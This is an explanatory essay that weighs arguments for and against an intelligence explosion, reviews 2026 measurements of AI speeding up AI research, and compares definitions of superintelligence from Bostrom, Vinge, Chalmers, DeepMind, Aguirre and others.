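If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with intelligence, so that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In a model Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

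Thorstad uses world population to show how such curves mislead. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it grew exponentially or even faster. A famous 1960 model extrapolated this growth to an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay rapid, and he thinks anyone who expects it to continue through several orders of magnitude needs to give many excellent reasons.

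He is right about intelligence explosions, but superintelligence doesn't need one. Doubling every two years would be far too slow for Bostrom's model, but it would produce a thousandfold gain in twenty years, which fits Chalmers's premises because they allow decades. The machines also don't have to make the improvements themselves if people can keep extending the method that produced them.

### Why research slows down

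Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of computer chip research also fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because companies spent vastly more on research.

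Thorstad concedes that AI could escape one cause of this decline, because it can hold far more knowledge than a person who has to spend years learning a field. But he argues that the remaining discoveries would be hard for any researcher, human or not.

Chips improved exponentially for over four decades even as ideas became harder to find, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. If companies can copy AIs that do research, effort could grow much faster than it ever has. So we can't tell from falling research productivity alone whether progress will slow.

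Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If a fraction f of a job can go s times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

When nine-tenths of a job goes a hundred times faster, the whole job goes about nine times faster, and it can never go more than ten times faster, however much faster that part gets. For AI, the remaining tenth might include building chip factories, mining materials and generating power. Physical limits add to the problem, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide and chips overheat if they draw too much power.

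But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. A bottleneck slows progress without limiting how far it can eventually go. The size of the bottleneck is also disputed. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might go fifty times faster. By the formula above, his guess implies that only about 2% of the work cannot be sped up. Neither he nor Thorstad measured this share.

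Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

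This evidence depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The study measured skill at chess and Go by Elo rating, a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating an earlier version. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential growth, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, now publishes one. It estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need to do them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) accepts that METR's chart has been one of the clearest ways to show exponential growth, but thinks it badly overstates what AI can do in real work.

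### Chollet's claim that progress stays linear

In the 2017 essay denying that general intelligence exists, Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already common and don't grow explosively. Better robots help manufacture better robots, and an empire's conquests give it the means to conquer more. In each case, he said, another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or counteracts the growth, which ends up linear or levels off.

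Chollet's main example is science, where researchers use past discoveries to make new ones. He judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. As knowledge expands, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. Chollet also held that no individual can build a mind greater than their own. In his view, civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AIs, which will then contribute to civilisation much as people do, without outpacing it.

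Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially even though it is full of bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. He broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracy and pointed out that people can't copy their knowledge as AI can. He also doubted that many minds working together always beat a single better one. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass everything people had learned about the game.

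The economy is a good counterexample to Chollet's general claim that no complex real system keeps growing exponentially, but it is a poor model for an intelligence explosion because it grows by only a few per cent a year. AlphaGo Zero is a better model, but a program can play millions of games of Go and learn the result of each immediately, while testing a new way to train AI may use thousands of chips for weeks.

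Chollet's example of mathematics is less convincing since AI systems solved a burst of famous open problems in 2026, which shows that a field can speed up abruptly when AI starts doing research in it. But people built those systems, so this doesn't refute his view that AI would be slow to improve itself.

### A model of effort and difficulty

Both disputes turn on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. A simple model makes this precise. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and suppose that AI does the research. Better software then means more research effort. The number a measures how strongly that extra effort speeds up progress, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is

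k × A^(a−b),

where k sets the starting pace. Let A be 1 today and k be 1 per year, which means that software would become about 2.7 times better in a year if the rate never changed.

If a−b = 0.2, effort outruns difficulty, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The number of years needed to reach level A is

5 × (1 − A^(−0.2)),

and A becomes infinite after five years. If a−b = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and reaching level A takes

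5 × (A^0.2 − 1)

years. Growth keeps slowing but never stops.

Bostrom's argument is a more extreme version of this model. In it, intelligence changes at a rate equal to "optimization power" (roughly, the effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (roughly, how hard the system is to improve). Thorstad explains that if effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential, which corresponds to a−b = 0. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, so that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. That makes a−b equal to 1, five times the value in the explosive case above.

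Bostrom justified this by supposing that AI had doubled in ability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with the history of chips and software. Thorstad replies that effort on chips was far from constant, and that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence. These objections remove Bostrom's support for a value of 1, but they don't establish whether the true value is above or below zero. Even a small positive value is enough for an explosion if nothing else prevents it.

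### What a ceiling changes

No real software can become infinitely good. Suppose that the best possible software is either 10 times or 10,000 times better than today's, and that progress follows the model until it gets there. (In reality it would slow down as it approached the ceiling, so the true times would be longer.)

| | Ceiling at 10 times today's level | Ceiling at 10,000 times today's level |
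|---|---|---|
| a−b = 0.2 | Reached in 1.8 years | Reached in 4.2 years |
| a−b = −0.2 | Reached in 2.9 years | Reached in 26.5 years |

With the low ceiling, it hardly matters whether progress speeds up or slows down, because either way software gets ten times better within about three years and then stops improving. With the high ceiling, the same small difference in a−b determines whether the change takes four years or a generation.

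Until software gets close to its limit, the two ceilings produce the same curve. A company that watches its research accelerate can learn something about a−b, but not how long the acceleration will last. Not knowing the limit therefore weakens claims about how far an intelligence explosion would go, but not evidence that one has begun. A tenfold gain in A is also not the same as a tenfold gain in intelligence, because it might only let the owner of the chips run ten times as many copies of the same AI.

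In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to estimate how far away the ceiling is. Using human learning as a benchmark, they asked how much less computation a person needs than an AI to learn similar abilities, and how much more efficient AI could become than a person.

At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. If an AI of similar ability took 10²⁶ operations to train, the brain would show that a hundredfold improvement in efficiency is possible, and larger improvements could be possible too. But if the brain performs 10²¹ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely but did not rule out, a person uses 10³⁰ operations and the comparison shows no room for improvement. The comparison also leaves out the work that evolution did on the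 brain before birth. And today's AI doesn't have the same abilities as a person, so it is hard to say which AI to compare with which human.

### More computing power and other routes

AI that improves its own software is only one way past the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, several of which could operate at once:

- developers give existing methods more computing power and data;
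- researchers discover a fundamentally different approach to AI;
- large groups of AI systems achieve together what no single system could;
- AI improves AI, in the loop that Good described.

The first pathway depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. A company whose new algorithm needs a third of the computation is in the same position as one that has tripled its stock of chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends:

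1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold growth a year. The table shows what each factor would amount to if it continued for ten years.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | About 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | About 59,000 times |

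Even after rounding down, effective compute would be ten billion times larger in a decade. Spending is the weakest part of the projection, because a company that spends $100 billion a year now would have to spend about $950 trillion a year by then, several times the output of the world economy. Revenue could support rapid growth for a while, though the size of the economy would eventually limit it. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

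If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 3 million in ten years. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running AI to fall slightly more slowly, by a factor of at least four a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so AI would become far more widely available even if it stopped getting smarter.

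Genewein and colleagues also discuss frictions that could slow each pathway. Developers could run out of good training data, although AI may be able to generate more by acting in simulations and in the real world. More advanced systems may need so much computation that they use up the savings. Tasks that still require people could delay the work that depends on them. Like Thorstad, Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and note that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve. They don't know when that would happen to AI research.

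No one knows how much all this computing power would increase AI's ability, either. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, then tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces one step a year, the kind of linear progress Thorstad describes. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

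### Measurements from 2026

AI companies now use their own systems for much of their research, so people can measure the feedback loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a research staff that relied on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a person, and each experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

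These figures measure activity, and OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them. OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, which helps explain the extra experiments. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on where agents succeed and fail. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

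Such uneven abilities create the bottlenecks that Thorstad expects. Thomas Kwa, in a personal analysis that some of his colleagues at METR reject, explains why producing much more code need not speed up research equally. If programming takes half of researchers' time, and every project needs programming and other work in fixed proportions, then even an AI that made programming instantaneous would let them finish only twice as many projects.

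Coming up with ideas may be one of the parts of AI research that resist automation. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two leading models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Both fell far short. The test directly measures the ability that recursive self-improvement needs, though it covers only one research problem.

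The best evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

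The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

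The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against the view that self-improvement would stall immediately, but weaker evidence against Thorstad, who allows for rapid early gains and expects the obstacles to build up over many rounds.

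Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI researchers. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Since these indexes also reflect growth in computing power, a doubled rate isn't enough to determine a−b.

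Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI's help only makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress would then have slowed without that help, but with it continues at a steady rate, as in the model when a−b is zero.

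Forecasters have given more weight to the signs of acceleration. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so the forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmation of such estimates.

Naam thinks data from inside OpenAI and Google contradicts forecasts of this kind. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark, he calculates that the best AI of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, which implies tasks of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times, which is still large. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible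 for anyone, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are.

Low reliability also matters less in research where successes are easy to recognise. If an agent succeeds at a task 46% of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts give it about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A lab can make good use of such an agent if it can quickly identify a successful attempt, for example by checking whether a program runs faster. If only an experienced researcher can tell which of the five results is right, that researcher's time limits how fast the work can go.

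## How definitions of superintelligence differ

If AI keeps speeding up AI research, people could agree about what the resulting machines can do and still disagree about whether they are superintelligent. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, traces similar disputes about AGI to details that definitions leave out. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, doesn't tell us which people or which tasks, or how much effort and help each side gets. Definitions of superintelligence differ on five such questions:

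- Whom must the machine beat? These people are the definition's comparison class.
- On how many tasks must it beat them?
- By what margin?
- Under what conditions of time, tools and reliability?
- Does the definition measure ability, or power over the world?

Scholars have mostly defined superintelligence by ability. Power enters mainly in newer terms from people who worry about an AI takeover.

### Faster minds and better minds

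*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) distinguishes "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity". A weakly superhuman machine thinks exactly like an ordinary intelligent person, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds, but it would never have an idea that the person couldn't eventually have had. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks, after tens of thousands of years of subjective time. Strong superhumanity takes more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say what the difference would be, but he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand dog years, would arrive at any human insight.

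Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and describes three forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Quality is the hardest form to measure because we know what it means to double a machine's speed or the number of its copies, but not the quality of its thinking.

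Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that only becomes faster doesn't become more intelligent. The fast person would be a speed superintelligence for Bostrom, weakly superhuman for Vinge, and only human-level AI for Chalmers.

This disagreement would matter less if each form led to the others. Bostrom argues that any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the other two. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) finds this conclusion odd for a mind that is merely faster. Vinge's example of the dog supports Wilks, because extra time doesn't help a mind that lacks the necessary concepts. But people have already invented mathematics, computers and AI. A machine that thought like a person could do centuries of such work in a few hours, wherever it didn't have to wait for experiments. Bostrom's claim is reasonable for a human-level mind, if people could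 eventually have designed a better mind themselves.

### Which people, and by how much

A machine that matched the best surgeon at surgery, the best lawyer at law and so on would have a wider range than anyone who has ever lived, but it wouldn't beat the best specialist in any field. Whether it is better than every human depends on whether we compare it with one person at a time across all fields or with the best person in each field.

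Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* required a superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. The definition in his 2014 book refers only to "humans" rather than to the best human brains. The book also describes a "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity.

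*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A system at the top level, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a system that reaches the top level across a wide range of mental tasks is an artificial superintelligence. The top level requires no minimum margin, so a machine slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify.

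Chalmers requires AI++ to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. How far this is depends on the scale. On a scale where a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100, AI++ starts at 199 if "as far beyond" means the same difference, and at 10,000 if it means the same ratio. Chalmers recognises the problem and suggests that we could require a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred. He adds that the measure must fit our intuitions, because otherwise a hundredfold gain might not amount to much.

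Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks there is no single human level, because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, therefore sets out several grades of AI. "Human-competitive" AI performs a broad range of tasks at an average human level, and "expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at an expert's level. "Full" AGI does essentially everything at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise, whether through speed, quality or breadth. As a bare minimum for superintelligence, Aguirre imagines many AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, that run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate superbly.

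Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for something beyond a machine that equals the top experts in every field. Genewein and colleagues write that a system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. The same machine could therefore be AGI under Aguirre's definition and a modest superintelligence under theirs.

Genewein and colleagues' own definition is much more demanding, though. The machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must do this on virtually all tasks, in about a tenth of the time or less. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, while the machine would have about one year. A machine that thought like a single expert would have to run about 200,000 times faster than a person to do the same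 number of hours of work, and it would still know only one specialism.

The date keeps the standard from rising as better tools make people more capable. With unlimited tools, a group of experts could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Chalmers also fixes his baseline at the abilities of present-day people. He counts anyone with a brain implant that aids thinking as an artificial system, so enhanced people wouldn't raise the standard.

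Nobody could run DeepMind's contest, because each task would require hiring an entire research field for a decade and taking away its modern computers. In practice, judges would have to guess how the experts would have done. The time condition also conflicts with the real-time limit on experiments, which Genewein and colleagues accept. No machine can finish a five-year drug trial in one year. Either such tasks are exceptions, or the tenfold speed-up, which they offer as a rough figure, must apply only to the thinking.

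Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative called "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. This can be a much harder test than beating people, as it was in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also used computers. People could still help programs that would have beaten them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI, which amounts to denying that it will be superintelligent in this sense. Their claim could be true even of a machine that easily beat 20,000 experts from 2010.

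They rejected the alternative partly because it might set a far higher bar, if people can keep extending their abilities with AI long after AI has overtaken them. They also thought it would encourage a mistake, because even if people had no useful thinking to add, someone would still have to use the system to produce results that people find worthwhile.

The table compares the main definitions, all of which measure ability.

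| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | Tasks | Margin | Time, tools and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's strong superhumanity | People in general | Not stated | Apparently profound | Greater speed alone is not enough |
| Bostrom's 2014 definition | Humans, without saying which | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | Greater speed can be enough |
| Chalmers's AI++ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence in general | At least the gap between that human and a mouse | Greater speed alone is not enough |
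| Top level of *Levels of AGI* | Every individual person | A wide range of mental tasks | Any | No fixed conditions |
| Aguirre's, from Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | All domains | Large | Greater speed can be enough |
| DeepMind's, from Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | A clear step above human level | People get ten years and 2010 technology; the machine gets about a tenth of the time and must win reliably |

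Only DeepMind's definition mentions reliability, although it can reverse the verdict. Suppose that a job has 100 steps and that one uncorrected error ruins it. A brilliant machine that fails at one step in 100 will complete the job

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time, while a slower person who fails at one step in 1,000 will complete it about 90% of the time. The machine might do better work at nearly every step and still be the worse choice for the job.

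### A scale without a threshold

Legg and Hutter's score measures an agent's intelligence without comparing the agent to people. It is a weighted sum of the rewards the agent can expect across all computable environments. Each environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A gain in an environment with a 10-bit program counts as much as the same gain in 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs.

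Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no computer can work out K for all of them. To show that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever without giving an answer, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. If another language needs 10 more bits to describe an environment, that environment's weight falls to 1/1,024 of what it was, so two versions of the score could rank the same machines differently. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice.

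The score forms a continuum, with Hutter's ideal agent AIXI at the top. No point on it marks the start of human-level intelligence or of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues therefore don't define either term very sharply, since all they need is a significant gap between the two. That is enough for discussing how AI might develop, but anyone who asks whether a particular machine is superintelligent still has to choose a cut-off. Genewein and colleagues also suggest limiting the sum to tasks of present and future human interest. This would make the score more relevant, but somebody would have to decide which tasks those are.

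### Whether we can rank minds at all

A single score makes sense only if all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Kelly, in his essay for The Technium, denies that they can. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects AI to be just as varied. He writes that machines as a class have long beaten people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He would rather call AI an alien intelligence than a superhuman one.

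*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), develops this objection. They call AI "strange" because its abilities are jagged, with one system far exceeding people on some tasks and falling below them on others. To give it a single score, we would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one matters and combine the results, and equally reasonable methods might give the same system very different scores. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because a high score may go with other abilities in people but not in machines. By the same reasoning, one absurd mistake, such as an image classifier taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't prove that a machine lacks intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions.

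They are right that jagged abilities make a single score arbitrary. But Bostrom's definition doesn't need one, because it compares machines with people one domain at a time. If a machine beats people at every task, it comes out ahead however much weight we give to each. A few exceptions needn't change the result. Suppose that people score 1 on each of ten tasks, and that a machine scores 3 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth. If the tenth task has weight w and the others share the rest, the machine's average is

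3(1 − w) + 0.1w,

which is above 1 unless w is more than about 0.69. To rank people higher, someone would have to think that the tenth task mattered more than twice as much as the other nine put together. The exception is an ability that everything else depends on. If the tenth task is telling truth from falsehood, it makes sense to judge the machine by its lowest score instead of its average.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If we can judge that without a perfect measure of breadth, we don't need one to judge that some possible machine would be far more capable than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from the brain, so they think AI is much more likely to combine superhuman strengths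 with gaps than to beat us at virtually everything. If that prediction is right, Bostrom's definition makes sense but may never apply to anything.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence suggests where one of these gaps might lie. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), he points out that people can think far more than they can communicate, while computers can share results about as fast as they produce them. If our emotional intelligence comes from this bottleneck, a machine without it might never match us in every respect. It would then not be superintelligent under a definition that required superiority in all respects. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows an exception, though emotional intelligence would be a large one, and his earlier definition included social skills.

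In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, want researchers to stop aiming for generality. They argue that people aren't general either. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player, seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and ordinary programs easily beat him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

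Their proposed goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. A system that knew no chemistry could therefore rank above one that knew a lot, if it learned new subjects faster. Like the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, they expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, partly because training on one task can make a system worse at another. An AI trained both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would probably do worse at each task than a specialist.

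This differs less from superintelligence than it seems. An AI that could learn to beat people at any human task would be at least as broad as Bostrom's definition requires, since that definition allows exceptions. Measuring the speed of learning also brings back the problem of how to weight different tasks, because a machine may learn languages quickly and plumbing slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues also admit that a general system might keep up with specialists by sending each job to a specialised part of itself. Its users would then have a single system that did everything. Genewein and colleagues similarly allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

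Other critics accept that machines may far outperform us, but only because they would have faster processors, more memory and instant communication between copies. These critics say the machines would still reason in the same basic ways as people do. On this view, an expert can explain any sound idea to a motivated person who has enough time, so no machine could have thoughts that were forever beyond us. That may be true, and it is a fair reply to anyone who describes superintelligence as incomprehensible by nature. But most definitions depend on how well a machine performs, whatever the reason. Time also matters in practice, since a person might need forty years to understand a plan that has to be checked within a week. Kelly makes a related point when he argues that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory.

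These objections show that "superintelligence" has no sharp boundary, but a vague word can still have clear cases. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet some people are plainly bald. A pocket calculator is clearly not a superintelligence, although it far exceeds us at arithmetic. A machine that beat DeepMind's 20,000 experts at every task would be a superintelligence by most definitions, though perhaps not by Chalmers's. The disputes are about machines in between, and better tests won't settle all of these disputes. Aguilera Briones points out that people use "intelligence" to express approval as well as to describe. People who value different abilities can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about how intelligent a machine is.

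### Proposals for clearer terms

Some people who worry about AI takeover use "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that could far outthink all of humanity together. They would let plain "superintelligence" cover weaker systems, because they expect people to use a short, attractive word loosely whatever its inventors meant, and they think a clumsier phrase is more likely to keep its meaning. Opponents answer that "superintelligence" already suggests something in a different category from people, as Superman is from even the strongest man. They see no reason to let companies use the word to advertise lesser products.

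"Overwhelming" can also shift the measure from ability to power, because whether an AI overwhelms humanity depends partly on humanity. The same program might count as an overwhelming superintelligence in a world with badly defended computer networks but not in one with good defences. Some people therefore prefer "takeover-capable AI" for any system that could seize control, however intelligent it is. They also distinguish an AI that nobody could control from a weaker one that could build such an AI if it got enough chips, since people might still stop the weaker one by keeping the chips from it.

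Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recommends naming the exact milestone one means instead of using the term AGI. She compares AGI to a cloud. From far away, people could point to it and be roughly understood, but AI is now inside the cloud, past some definitions of AGI and well short of others, so the term misleads. She suggests that people who expect an intelligence explosion talk about fully automated AI research, and that those who expect permanent mass unemployment talk about AI that adapts as well as people do. For those worried that AI could do without humans, the milestone is self-sufficient AI, which no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones needn't arrive together, since an AI could take over all AI research while people still built every chip it ran on.

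Toner still finds "superintelligence" a useful term for AI that is far smarter than people in most or all ways, because she thinks such AI is distant enough for a loose term to be clear. This may not last, since AGI was once equally distant. She also cites AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's warning that phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" lose people's attention and mean different things to different readers. Toner suggests describing vivid results instead, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows about tenfold every year. That would be much easier to check than DeepMind's contest, but it measures AI's effect on the world rather than its intelligence.

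## Which definitions current AI meets, and how governments use the word

Today's strongest AI systems meet the least demanding definitions of superintelligence but fall short of those that most scholars use. In December 2026, the leading public models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and both companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

### Better than everyone in one domain

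AI has clearly passed this bar. The best evidence is in mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Test scores also support this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the model devised its own compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans.

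Near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than solved problems, because once a model gets almost everything right, the test can't show whether it is better than the best person, or by how much. R&D World adds that ARC-AGI-3's games are bounded and deterministic, unlike most situations people face.

It is also unclear how wide a domain has to be. Mathematics includes deciding which conjectures are worth stating, and AI's proofs of conjectures that other people stated don't show that it is superhuman at choosing them.

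Outperforming people in one domain is too low a bar to define superintelligence. By that standard, Deep Blue was superintelligent in 1997 because of its chess. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has been better than any person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody has called it AGI.

### Better than most people at most tasks

AI probably meets this standard for mental work done on a computer. A single model can debug a program, summarise a contract, read Amharic and explain a proof, and few adults can do all four.

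The verdict is not very impressive, because most people have never learned most skilled tasks. AI does less well against people who do the task for a living. For example, OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Fletcher and Khan complain that companies' definitions of AGI don't specify which people to compare AI with, so "human" could mean the best person at a task, an average person or one picked at random.

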